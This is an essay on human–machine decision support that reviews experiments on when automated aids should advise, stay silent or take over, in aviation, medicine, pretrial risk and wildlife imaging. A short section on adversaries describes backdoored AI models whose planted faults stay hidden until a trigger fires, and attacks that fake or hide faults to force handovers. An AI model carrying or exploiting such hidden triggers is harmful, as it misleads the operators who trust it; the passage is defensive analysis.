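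Doctors have less control over restrictions on medical software. Congress wrote the criteria, the FDA interprets them, and developers decide what to build. To avoid device regulation, a developer may leave out a directive, which may make sense for the ordinary appointments the developer had in mind. But an emergency doctor treating a dying patient can't make the program give that directive.

Companies that use commercial AI models are in a similar position. Park points out that they can change their prompts and procedures, but not how the vendor trained the model. If the model can't give the advice they need, they can accept the limit, switch vendors or decide without AI. Switching vendors takes too long in an emergency, so they need to find out beforehand which questions the model will not answer and who will answer them instead.

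## Experiments with restricted advice

A company can find out in advance which questions its model will not answer, but it also needs to know whether people make better decisions without those answers. Researchers have tested this by giving people information without recommendations and by giving them advice only some of the time.

### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but the crew can't easily tell by how much. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) point out that icing sensors mainly detect the ice itself, not its effect on the aircraft's performance and control. Their example is an ATR 72 that rolled out of control near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994. Its flight recorder stored 96 measurements that later helped investigators find the cause, but none of them reached the crew in time. Bragg and colleagues were developing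 a system that would estimate the effect of ice from changes in how the aircraft flew.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested how an aid for handling in-flight icing should present its findings to pilots. Their experiment, published in 2001, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. A status display might show that ice had formed on the tail, while a command display might show an instruction to retract the flaps.

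Accurate displays of both kinds helped pilots handle the icing, but pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than the group with no aid. The harm was especially large with command displays and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

Perfect reliability may be a stricter condition than necessary. Suppose a correct command raises a pilot's chance of handling the icing well by 10 percentage points, while a wrong one lowers it by 30. A status display adds 8 points when it is right and subtracts 10 when it is wrong. These figures are invented, but they show how the better choice can depend on reliability:

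| How often the aid is right | Average effect of status display | Average effect of command display |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.1 points | +8.0 points |
| 80% | +4.4 points | +2.0 points |
| 60% | +0.8 points | −6.0 points |

In this example, commands are better if the aid is right more than about 91% of the time, and worse than no aid if it is right less than 75% of the time. A command display could therefore be the best choice in normal conditions and the worst in adverse ones.

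Bad weather could easily make an icing aid less reliable. In simulations by Bragg and colleagues, long waves of rising and sinking air sometimes slowed the aircraft in a way that resembled icing. In their flight tests, turbulence seems to have distorted some estimates of the ice's effect.

The pilots' experiment is directly relevant to adverse conditions because it combined a real hazard with a faulty aid. But each group had only nine pilots, and Sarter and Schroeder also varied the aid's accuracy, the type of icing, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on. Even two settings for each would give 16 combinations, so each pilot would face most of them only once. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much worse commands are in a particular situation.

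### Identifying and engaging targets

Two military simulations also found that wrong recommendations can do more harm than wrong information. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. One group received information about each aircraft's identity, another received recommendations and a third received both. According to a summary in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's paper on the stages of automation, all three groups benefited equally when the aid was reliable. When it was unreliable, wrong recommendations harmed performance much more than wrong information.

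Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that working out the response themselves may make people more aware of its consequences and of possible errors.

In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people in a simulated command post decide which unit should engage which target. The researchers compared an aid that organised information with three that helped choose an action. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

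Reliable help made decisions faster. With the 80% reliable aids, errors reduced accuracy more when the aid recommended an action than when it only organised information. With the 60% reliable aids, errors in both recommendations and organised information reduced accuracy. A likely explanation is that people rely more on recommendations from an aid that is usually right, so they are less prepared for its occasional errors.

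This suggests that restricting an aid to information gives the most protection when a normally dependable system suddenly fails. It may give much less when the system's data have been poor for some time, because the information is unreliable too. Neither experiment shows how people would respond to a long run of errors, such as those from a jammed sensor. They might notice the problem and stop using the aid, or they might already have acted on the bad information.

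### Trauma doctors under time pressure

Mastrianni and colleagues found that recommendations helped clinicians even though some were wrong. They recruited 35 clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency doctors, from six American hospital systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

A voice described each case for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish answering. They had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a display organised the patient's information as it arrived. In the other six, the same kind of display also recommended for or against each of the two treatments once the description ended. Three of these 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

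The analysis covered 816 decisions, excluding those of one participant who had technical problems. An odds ratio above 1 means the first condition in the comparison produced more correct decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
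| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second comparison is statistically significant. Clinicians did better with information and recommendations than with no support, but the experiment does not show that adding recommendations was better than information alone. It also does not show that information alone was useless, since the interval includes a large benefit as well as a small loss.

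The timing of the answers makes it harder to credit the recommendations for the improvement. Clinicians chose some final answers before the description ended, when no recommendation had appeared and they had the same kind of support in both conditions. Of these answers, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in those with information alone.

Part of this gap arises because wrong answers that people later corrected no longer count as early answers. But only 16 of the 408 decisions in the recommendation condition changed from wrong to right after the recommendation appeared, too few to explain the whole gap. Chance or differences between the cases may account for some of the apparent benefit.

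The late timing probably also limited the harm from wrong recommendations. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions, but changed a right answer to a wrong one in only two. In most of the 71, they had already answered and did not change their minds. Correct recommendations had limited influence too, as clinicians corrected an earlier mistake in 15 of the 203 decisions in which they saw one.

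In about a third of the decisions with recommendations, clinicians had moved on before the advice appeared. Earlier recommendations would reach more clinicians in time, but the computer would have less information about the patient and would probably make more mistakes. Mastrianni and colleagues regard this trade-off as a major obstacle to using recommendations in emergencies.

The experiment provides useful evidence about time pressure, especially because the participants were trained for such decisions. It provides less evidence about failed equipment, because the researchers introduced errors only into the recommendations, and clinicians could still check those against accurate patient information. The pilots in the icing experiment had a harder problem if the aid misjudged the ice and they had no other way to measure its effect.

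Recommendations could also have more influence in a real hospital. Some clinicians worried about the legal consequences of ignoring the system, or about losing their colleagues' trust. A junior doctor said it might be harder to disagree with the AI during a real emergency.

### Learning when to advise

These experiments changed what people saw, but a system can also choose whether to advise in each case. Noti and Chen (2022) tested an early version of this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Their participants estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would commit another crime or fail to appear in court.

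Each person first made an estimate about a defendant without help. A program then decided whether to show them an algorithm's estimate, which they could use to revise their own. Noti and Chen trained this program on 6,250 earlier estimates by 250 people. They labelled each one "advise" if the algorithm had been more accurate than the person, and "do not advise" otherwise. The program learned to predict the label from the defendant's details and the two estimates.

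In the main experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants. Noti and Chen scored each risk estimate as 1 minus the squared error. For example, an estimate of 30% for a defendant who then complied with the release terms would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | How often they adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
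| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was actually more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The adoption rates exclude cases where the two estimates already agreed. The program gave advice in 37% of cases, and people who used it did better than those who always saw the algorithm's estimate. Advising in random cases led to worse results than advising in every case, so the improvement came from choosing the right cases, not just from advising less. The last row shows how much better a perfect program could do, but no real program could match it because it used data on what each defendant later did.

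The improvement over constant advice was modest, and one kind of error became more common. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as "high risk". With the program, people wrongly rated 23% of compliant defendants as high risk, down from 38%, but they wrongly rated 51% of non-compliant defendants as low risk, up from 42%. A similar rise in missed cases could be dangerous in a system that helps people detect threats.

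Selective advice also seemed to preserve a useful part of people's own judgment, which could matter if the machine later fails. The algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped doing so too, even though people's estimates of zero were more accurate than their average estimate. People who received selective advice still estimated zero in 11% of cases, about as often as those who received no advice.

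The experiment did not test whether restricting advice would help in an emergency. Its participants were not judges, and they had to answer before the program could decide whether to advise them. A pilot with two seconds to act would not have time to answer first. The program had also been trained on similar cases, and might choose badly in conditions that its training data did not cover.

### Putting a value on advice

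Noti and Chen trained their program to predict which estimate would be more accurate. A later model also takes into account whether the person will accept the advice, and the time and effort needed to consider it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, express the expected loss from a decision as

*L* = *p* × *V*(*y*, *ŷ*) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(*y*, *h*) + *α*

where:

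- *y* is the correct answer, *ŷ* is the machine's advice and *h* is the person's initial decision.
- *V*(*y*, *d*) is the harm from making decision *d* when *y* is correct.
- *p* is the probability that the person accepts advice that contradicts their decision.
- *α* is the cost of considering that disagreement, which applies only if the advice contradicts the person.

The person accepts the advice with probability *p*, and the result then depends on whether the machine is right. Otherwise, it depends on whether the person's initial decision was right. The person spends time on the disagreement in both cases.

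The correct answer isn't available to the machine, so it estimates the probability of each possible answer. It gives advice only if doing so has a lower expected loss than leaving the person's initial decision unchanged.

The rule is simpler for a yes-or-no question if every mistake has a loss of 1. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is right when it disagrees with the person. Without advice, the expected loss is *q*, because the person is wrong whenever the machine is right. With advice, it is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* + *α*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the net benefit of advice:

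*p*(2*q* − 1) − *α*

Suppose the person accepts half of the advice that contradicts them. The benefit then depends on the machine's accuracy and the cost of the interruption:

| Situation | *q* | *α* | Net benefit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.20 | Advise |
| Poor sensor data | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.15 | Abstain |
| Very little time | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.20 | Abstain |

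The second row assumes that the machine detects that its data are poor. If it still estimates *q* as 0.80, it will advise, resulting in a net loss of 0.15.

Wolczynski and colleagues built a program based on the full model and tested it on data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs. They simulated the human decision-makers, giving them different strengths, weaknesses and levels of confidence. The program estimated *p* from the person's confidence and its own, since people are more likely to accept confident advice when they are unsure.

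In one simulation, a doctor diagnosed heart disease correctly for 90% of men but only 60% of women, and was highly confident about both. Most patients were men, but the program gave 65% of the advice that contradicted the doctor in women's cases, where it was most likely to help.

Across the simulations, a program that always advised often did more harm than good, even when it was more accurate than the person. The selective program mostly avoided this. It also limited losses in settings meant to represent emergency medicine, where at least half of the contradictory advice had to improve a decision to justify the interruption. But it had few opportunities to help in such settings.

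"Value" depends on the losses the designers assign to different mistakes. In another simulation, missing a case of heart disease counted as three times the loss of a false alarm. The selective program reduced the total loss but increased the number of mistakes by 17.6%, because its advice led the doctor to diagnose more healthy patients with the disease. That may be acceptable when a missed case could be fatal, but not if unnecessary treatment is also dangerous.

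The model also encourages the program to choose advice that people are likely to accept. This makes sense if the aim is to improve decisions, since ignored advice only wastes time. But it conflicts with using restrictions to limit a machine's influence, because a program could give less advice and still gain influence by selecting the cases where its advice is most persuasive. Noti and Chen reduced this risk by training their risk algorithm only for accuracy and using a separate program to decide when to show the algorithm's estimates.

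### Advice during a series of decisions

Many operators make a series of decisions in which advice on one affects the choices available later. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models this mathematically. At each step, the machine can recommend an action or leave the person to decide. It predicts how likely the person is to follow each recommendation. Each recommendation it makes reduces the reward by a penalty, *β*.

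Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy gives advice only when advising now, and continuing with the best advice afterwards, would raise the expected reward by at least *β* compared with giving no further advice. For example, if *β* is 2 and a driver without advice can expect a reward of 10 for the rest of the trip, the machine should advise only if advising now could raise that to at least 12. Increasing *β* removes the less important advice first.

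A designer could adapt the restriction to an operator's workload by raising *β* when the operator is busy, leaving only advice about critical moments. Chen and colleagues did not test this with overloaded operators. One drawback is that if stress makes an operator less likely to follow advice, the machine may calculate that advising is not worthwhile, even though the operator is making more mistakes.

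In the model, the probability that someone will follow a given recommendation is fixed for each situation. Wolczynski and colleagues' 2024 program estimates this probability from confidence levels. In both models, the machine's earlier silence has no effect on how the person responds to its next piece of advice.

### How silence affects later advice

A later experiment tested whether it does. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest or which credit card to choose. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. Each question had two good answers and at least two worse ones. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

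One group received advice on every question. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions. The researchers chose these two at random, although they had told participants that the AI would give advice when it judged that its input would help. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two questions, where the researchers measured how often people accepted it. All the advice recommended a good answer.

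The effect depended on how knowledgeable people thought they were about finance:

| Participants | Accepted advice after constant advice | Accepted advice after some abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. The decline among people with lower self-rated expertise was not significant on its own, so the experiment does not establish that abstention made them less willing to accept advice.

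Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice more than it increased acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later, while those who experienced abstentions accepted it 61% of the time early and 67% later. An exploratory analysis suggested that abstention had a more positive effect on the accuracy of final answers for self-rated experts than for other people.

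Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. Self-rated experts who experienced abstentions reported less mental burden than those who always received advice (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). Other participants reported the same burden in both groups. But reduced burden accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of a total difference of about 15. Participants also rated their burden after finishing all the decisions, so the experiment can't show that it changed before their willingness to accept advice did.

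The two groups also differed in that, when one saw no advice, the other received a recommendation to choose the alternative good answer, so people who had already chosen well had to consider a pointless disagreement. The researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements explained the result. Still, the comparison may partly show the benefit of avoiding such disagreements, and withholding advice might help less if the advice were more useful.

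How expert people felt predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy before receiving advice did not. This could be a problem in an emergency, because a skilled person in an unfamiliar situation may feel much less expert than usual. A system designed for confident professionals may then withhold advice from people who have started to depend on it.

The researchers kept the advice equally good in both groups, which isolated the effect of abstention but left them unable to test how people respond to bad advice. The formula for the value of advice shows why this matters. This example assumes that abstention raises acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%, and it ignores the time and effort of considering the advice. If the machine is right in 80% of disagreements, abstention raises the expected number of mistakes avoided per disagreement from 0.23 to 0.32. If faulty data reduce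 its accuracy to 30%, abstention instead raises the expected number of extra mistakes from 0.15 to 0.21, unless people can tell that the advice has become worse.

Random abstention also doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. In real use, a machine is most likely to abstain when its data are poor or the case is unusual, which may be when the person most needs help. It could also abstain because the person's answer already looks right. An operator who sees only "No advice available" can't tell which reason applies.

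## Shifting authority and restricting advice compared

Adaptive autonomy changes who makes a decision, whereas an advice restriction changes what the machine tells the person making it. Inagaki's work on engine failures during takeoff is relevant to both because it covers when a computer should take over the decision and what the computer would have to tell the pilots if they kept authority.

### An engine failure at takeoff

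V1, the takeoff decision speed, is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to abort the takeoff and still stop on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which an aircraft with a failed engine can continue the takeoff and reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway. Pilots should therefore abort below V1 and continue above it.

Pilots sometimes make the wrong decision about whether to abort a takeoff, according to statistics in Inagaki's chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). They abort about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one in 1,000 of these aborted takeoffs ends in an overrun. In 58% of the overruns, the pilots had aborted above V1. Continuing the takeoff or stopping correctly could have prevented 80% of the overruns.

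Inagaki built a probability model of the decision with these assumptions:

- The engine warning may be false.
- Pilots need time to notice the warning, decide what it means and act.
- They may mistake a true warning for a false one, or the reverse.
- They may be unable to tell. A "trustful" pilot then assumes that the engine has failed, and a "distrustful" pilot assumes that it is working.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the situation.

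The model compares the expected cost after a warning if the computer decides (*A*), if a distrustful pilot decides (*D*) and if a trustful pilot decides (*T*).

| When the warning comes | Expected costs | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | *D* < *T* ≤ *A* | The pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | *D* < *T*, with no fixed place for *A* | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the computer can begin to stop in time | *D* < *T*, with no fixed place for *A* | Depends on the situation |
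| Almost at V1, when neither can begin to stop in time | *A* < *D* < *T* | The computer |

The computer does better in the last row because pilots may not realise that it is too late to stop. The engine failed before V1, when the rule tells them to abort. Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

In the last row, the computer could in effect only overrule a pilot who was aborting too late. It would never abort a takeoff itself, since Inagaki thinks no pilot would accept a computer that stopped the aircraft while they were trying to fly.

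Pilots could keep authority throughout only if the warning changed. Replacing "Engine failure" with "Go" makes the three costs in the last row equal, so the computer no longer has an advantage.

"Go" is unusually safe advice at that point because a faulty engine sensor can't make it wrong. If the engine has failed, the aircraft can't stop in time, and if the warning is false, there is no engine failure to stop for. An "Abort" message, however, is right only if the sensor is correct. Sarter and Schroeder's icing commands could also be wrong, and they did more harm than status displays when they were inaccurate.

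Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that the new "Go" and "Abort" messages were more effective than an "Engine Failure" caution. But better displays alone were still less effective than shifting authority. Inagaki does not say how large the difference was, so it is hard to judge whether the gain would justify overruling pilots.

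The messages can go out of date before a pilot acts on them. Suppose an aircraft is gaining four knots a second and an engine fails six knots below V1. "Abort" is good advice for only a second and a half, so a pilot who takes two seconds to act on it will begin to stop too late. Inagaki and colleagues argue that this "time-fragility" may also affect pilots' trust in the computer and their confidence in themselves. They propose a display that makes the time-fragility visible.

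The purely informative message did worst, the command did better, and shifting authority did best, so takeoff is a poor time to restrict a computer to giving information.

### Warning people or acting for them

Another experiment in Inagaki's chapter compared advice with authority in a less hurried setting. Thirty students ran a simulated heating plant in which pipes sometimes leaked or broke. In manual mode, the computer issued warnings and suggested actions but could not take them. In adaptive mode, it could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. Its warnings were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group.

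Participants had far more accidents in manual mode. The adaptive mode also limited water loss better after severe faults, even with unreliable warnings. But people managed small faults more efficiently than the computer did, especially when the warnings were reliable, and the results favoured keeping them in control to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. The computer's authority was most useful when a delay would do more harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

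Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, explain this advantage with a model of a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. Let *s* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *b* the probability that it notices the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning in time. The chance of preventing an accident is

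*s* × *b* with automatic braking, and *s* × *b* × *r* with a warning.

If *s* is 0.95, *b* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.7, automatic braking prevents 94% of these accidents and a warning prevents 66%. Automatic braking prevents more of them whenever *r* is below 1.

False alarms are equally common with both methods, but an unnecessary warning is annoying, while unnecessary emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but that gives a driver less time to respond to a warning. Waiting is therefore more suitable for a computer that can brake than for one that can only advise.

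### A numerical comparison

Neither experiment tested what happens if the machine stops advising when it hands over control. To see why this matters, suppose that conditions are adverse 10% of the time, and that the machine and an unaided human make correct decisions at the rates below. Suppose also that the human follows the machine's advice 80% of the time, regardless of its accuracy.

| | Normal conditions | Adverse conditions |
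|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95% | 60% |
| Unaided human | 85% | 75% |
| Human with advice | 93% | 63% |

The last figure comes from 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 75% = 63%. In adverse conditions, advice lowers the human's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

The overall results depend on who decides and whether the machine keeps advising:

| Who decides | Machine's advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human always | Always given | 90.0% |
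| Human always | Withheld in adverse conditions | 91.2% |
| Machine always | – | 91.5% |
| Machine normally, human in adverse conditions | Given after the handover | 91.8% |
| Machine normally, human in adverse conditions | Withheld after the handover | 93.0% |

In 1,000 decisions, the machine alone makes 85 mistakes. Giving the human authority in adverse conditions prevents only three of them if the advice continues, because real authority stays largely with the machine. Withholding the advice as well prevents another 12.

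Restricting advice is not enough by itself either. If the human always decides and the machine gives no advice in adverse conditions, performance is still slightly worse than the machine's alone, because the human does worse than the machine the other 90% of the time. The best arrangement both shifts authority and restricts advice.

This ranking reverses if the human performs badly under adverse conditions. If the unaided human's accuracy falls to 50%, a handover gives 50% accuracy without the machine's advice and 58% with it. But leaving the machine in charge gives 60%, so the machine should keep authority.

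If people follow a fixed share of the machine's advice, their accuracy always lies between their unaided accuracy and the machine's. The machine should therefore hand over control and give no advice when the human is more accurate, and keep control when the human is less accurate. Handing over control while continuing to give advice is a compromise that limits the loss if the designer has misjudged which of them is better.

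The example may be too pessimistic about people's ability to recognise bad advice. Suppose each decision has two options, errors are independent, and people accept 80% of the advice that would correct their mistakes. Advice then helps in adverse conditions if they accept fewer than 40% of the misleading suggestions.

The share of advice people follow also varies. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices were more likely to accept incorrect advice. If the human in the example followed the machine only 40% of the time, advice would reduce accuracy under adverse conditions to 69% instead of 63%. Withholding advice in those conditions therefore protects people who rely heavily on the machine more than people who already discount it.

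### Imperfect triggers and rusty operators

So far, the example has used a perfect trigger and a human in good practice. In the table below, the imperfect trigger misses half the adverse cases and fires in 5% of normal ones. The out-of-practice human is right 75% of the time in normal conditions and 65% in adverse ones.

| Change to the example | Machine alone | Handover with advice | Handover with silence |
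|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.0% |
| Trigger misses half the adverse cases | 91.5% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| Trigger also fires in 5% of normal cases | 91.5% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| Human is out of practice, perfect trigger | 91.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Human is out of practice, imperfect trigger | 91.5% | 91.4% | 90.9% |

Each problem reduces the benefit of a silent handover, and together they make it the worst of the three options. False alarms do a lot of harm because normal conditions are so common. When the trigger fires by mistake, the operator takes over a task the machine does well, without advice that would have been good.

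These figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. They show that to choose between the remedies, a designer needs to estimate how well people perform alone after a handover. Few tests measure this.

### A real test of silent handovers

One experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), did measure it, using a model that detects animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. When the model's score falls in a range where it is likely to be less accurate than a person, it defers the decision to a human.

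The researchers asked 198 people to judge 80 images on which the model had deferred. With each image, people saw a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both or neither. They were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% when they saw no message. On average, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The deferral message may have helped by warning people that the image was difficult, so that they concentrated harder. This suggests that a system that withholds its advice should still notify people that it is handing them the decision.

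The predictions did harm because, compared with no message, an incorrect prediction alone lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. At those rates, predictions would help only if the model were right on more than 63% of the images it deferred. The researchers chose the experiment's images so that the model was right on half of them. In testing, it was right on about 58% of all the images it deferred.

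This supports withholding advice after a handover, at least when there is good reason to doubt the machine's advice. But the effects were small, and people judged still images without the pressure of an emergency. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

### Time available

The numerical example accounts for whether decisions are right but not whether they come in time. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) note the same limitation in an earlier analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman, which compared the expected value of decisions under human and automated control. Inagaki's takeoff model adds a time window. If the human can't respond effectively within it, control should go to the automation.

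If there is a deadline and late decisions count as wrong, the unaided human in adverse conditions must finish on time in at least 80% of cases to match the machine, since 0.8 × 75% = 60%. Advice may also speed people up. If they always finished on time with advice, they would get 63% right. That is better than working alone if they would finish on time without advice in fewer than 84% of cases. Time pressure can therefore make a handover with advice the best choice, even when the advice is worse than the human's own judgment.

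With only a second or two to respond, as at V1, the machine may be the only one fast enough. With several minutes, a person can work out a response from information alone, and restricting advice becomes more attractive. For times in between, the choice depends on how long people take to respond, which designers can measure in a simulator.

### Dependence on detection

A scheme that shifts authority and a machine that abstains only in adverse conditions both have to detect when to do so, and both can fail for the same reason. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's criticism that most autonomous systems can't recognise their own limits and call for help. The human supervisor then has to watch for trouble and intervene in time, and people are poor at that kind of monitoring.

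Fixed advice restrictions avoid this problem, because a display that never recommends an action doesn't need a way to detect when its recommendations would be bad. But they also deprive the human of good advice in normal conditions. In the example, a human who never receives advice is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for one who always does.

Whether permanent silence is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. If mistakes in adverse conditions do the same harm as others, permanent silence does more harm than it prevents, because it causes 72 extra mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and prevents 12. The harms are equal only if each mistake in adverse conditions does six times as much harm as a mistake in other conditions. That could be true of a system for identifying military targets, but probably not of one that sorts invoices.

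### Vulnerability to an adversary

An adversary can attack either remedy by interfering with detection. Hiding a problem keeps an unreliable machine in charge, while faking a fault can silence a useful AI adviser or force a handover to a human who is busy elsewhere.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, describes a more difficult attack. An adversary can plant a fault by tampering with a model or its training data, and the model then behaves normally until a hidden trigger activates the fault. People may trust the model most just before it fails, because it has performed well for so long.

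Suppose such an attack reduces the machine's accuracy to 20% without triggering a handover. A human who still follows 80% of the machine's advice is right 31% of the time, while one who receives no advice is right 75% of the time. Giving the human authority therefore offers little protection here unless the advice is also cut off.

An attacker who can silence the machine does much less damage. In normal conditions, losing the machine's advice lowers human accuracy from 93% to 85%. When an attack is likely, it is therefore safer to withhold doubtful advice, if the human can do the job alone. An overloaded crew might not be able to, and an attacker could wait until the crew is overloaded before silencing the machine.

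### Accountability

When a machine hands over control, the human may become responsible for a situation the machine created. Pritchett complains that designers let autonomous systems act freely while the human remains responsible for a safe outcome.

Shifting authority to the machine may conflict with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that if the human must always be in control, automatic intervention is not allowed, even when it would prevent accidents that warnings would not. They also doubt that it is wise to blame people for a failure they had no time to prevent.

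Restricting advice fits existing rules more easily than shifting authority does, because the human still decides and the decision is more likely to be their own. But whoever designed the restriction should be accountable for the advice it withholds. If a computer detects a fire and a rule prevents it from alerting the pilot, investigators need to know about the rule as well as what the pilot did. A record of withheld advice would help them, just as a record of each shift in authority would show who had control at the time.

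Sharma and Pursiainen warn that letting machines make operational decisions can make it unclear whether designers, operators or owners are responsible. A system that changes both its authority and its advice from minute to minute could make this worse unless it records both.

### Skill

Both remedies rely on a human who can do the job with less help. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* points out that people who take over from failing automation have to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it. This can take longer than doing the task without automation from the start. Keeping their knowledge of fallback procedures fresh also takes time and money.

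An audience member at an event covered by the Flight Safety Foundation described this problem in airlines. Companies expect crews to fly manually when something malfunctions, but normally require them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

A scheme that hands over control only in adverse conditions gives people practice only when mistakes are most dangerous. Regularly working without advice, even when the machine is perfectly reliable, could keep their skills up. In the example, handing over 5% of normal decisions without advice would reduce overall accuracy by 0.45 percentage points. If that practice raised the human's accuracy in adverse conditions from 65% to 75%, it would add one percentage point to overall accuracy.

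This calculation depends on routine practice transferring to emergencies, which it may not do, because flying by hand on a clear day does not teach a pilot to recognise when instruments contradict each other. Simulators can provide that experience without risking an aircraft.

### Combining the remedies

Designers can combine remedies within one system. During a takeoff, the system could keep the fire bell silent, display "Go" when it is too late to stop, and resist a late attempt to abort. This would restrict one kind of advice, strengthen another, and shift authority only for a few seconds.

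People may object to the last part. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested similar interventions in a driving simulator. Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest people may welcome a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might have objected more to a real one.

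Inagaki and Sheridan's compromise is "soft protection". If a driver starts to move into the path of a faster car, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. This is weaker than a block because a determined driver can override it, but that also lets the driver correct the computer when it is wrong. The equivalent at takeoff would be throttle levers that became harder to pull back near V1.

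Soft protection is also less distracting than a spoken warning when the computer wrongly expects a lane change. If the driver goes straight on, they may never notice the extra stiffness.

After the heating-plant experiment, Inagaki proposed adding a "level 6.5" to the ten-level scale for situations where the human has no time to object. At this level, the computer announces what it will do and then does it. The human has no veto and so gains no authority, but the announcement may prevent them from being surprised and working against the computer.

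Sharma and Pursiainen vary human oversight by function. In a power grid, software balances loads within milliseconds without routine human involvement. People supervise steady operations and can override the AI. When restoring service, the AI needs their approval before making high-consequence changes. In a crisis, people set the AI's goals and limits.

Each of these arrangements could also restrict the software's advice. Software that balances loads rarely needs a human decision. When service is being restored, the software could show which lines are damaged and which hospitals lack power, but recommend an order of repairs only if its data are complete. Humans would still set priorities between hospitals and water pumps, with or without a recommendation.

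### When human and machine degrade together

Every arrangement so far depends on either the human or the machine performing adequately. Adverse conditions often impair both. Sharma and Pursiainen note that AI may fail when events go beyond its modelled assumptions, while stress and too much information impair human judgment. They still put humans in command during a crisis, partly because the trade-offs require political and legal accountability. Accountability is a good reason for people to set the goals, but it doesn't mean they will make accurate decisions.

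Cases that are difficult for a machine can also be difficult for people, such as an image of a distant animal hidden in grass. In the wildlife experiment, people who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images that the model classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. When a machine hands over its difficult cases, people will therefore be less accurate on them than their average across all cases suggests.

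Suppose that in adverse conditions the machine is right 60% of the time and the unaided human 55%. Handing the decision to the human gives 59% accuracy if the machine still offers advice and 55% if it doesn't. Neither shifting authority nor restricting advice raises accuracy above 60% unless someone can tell which of the machine's decisions are wrong.

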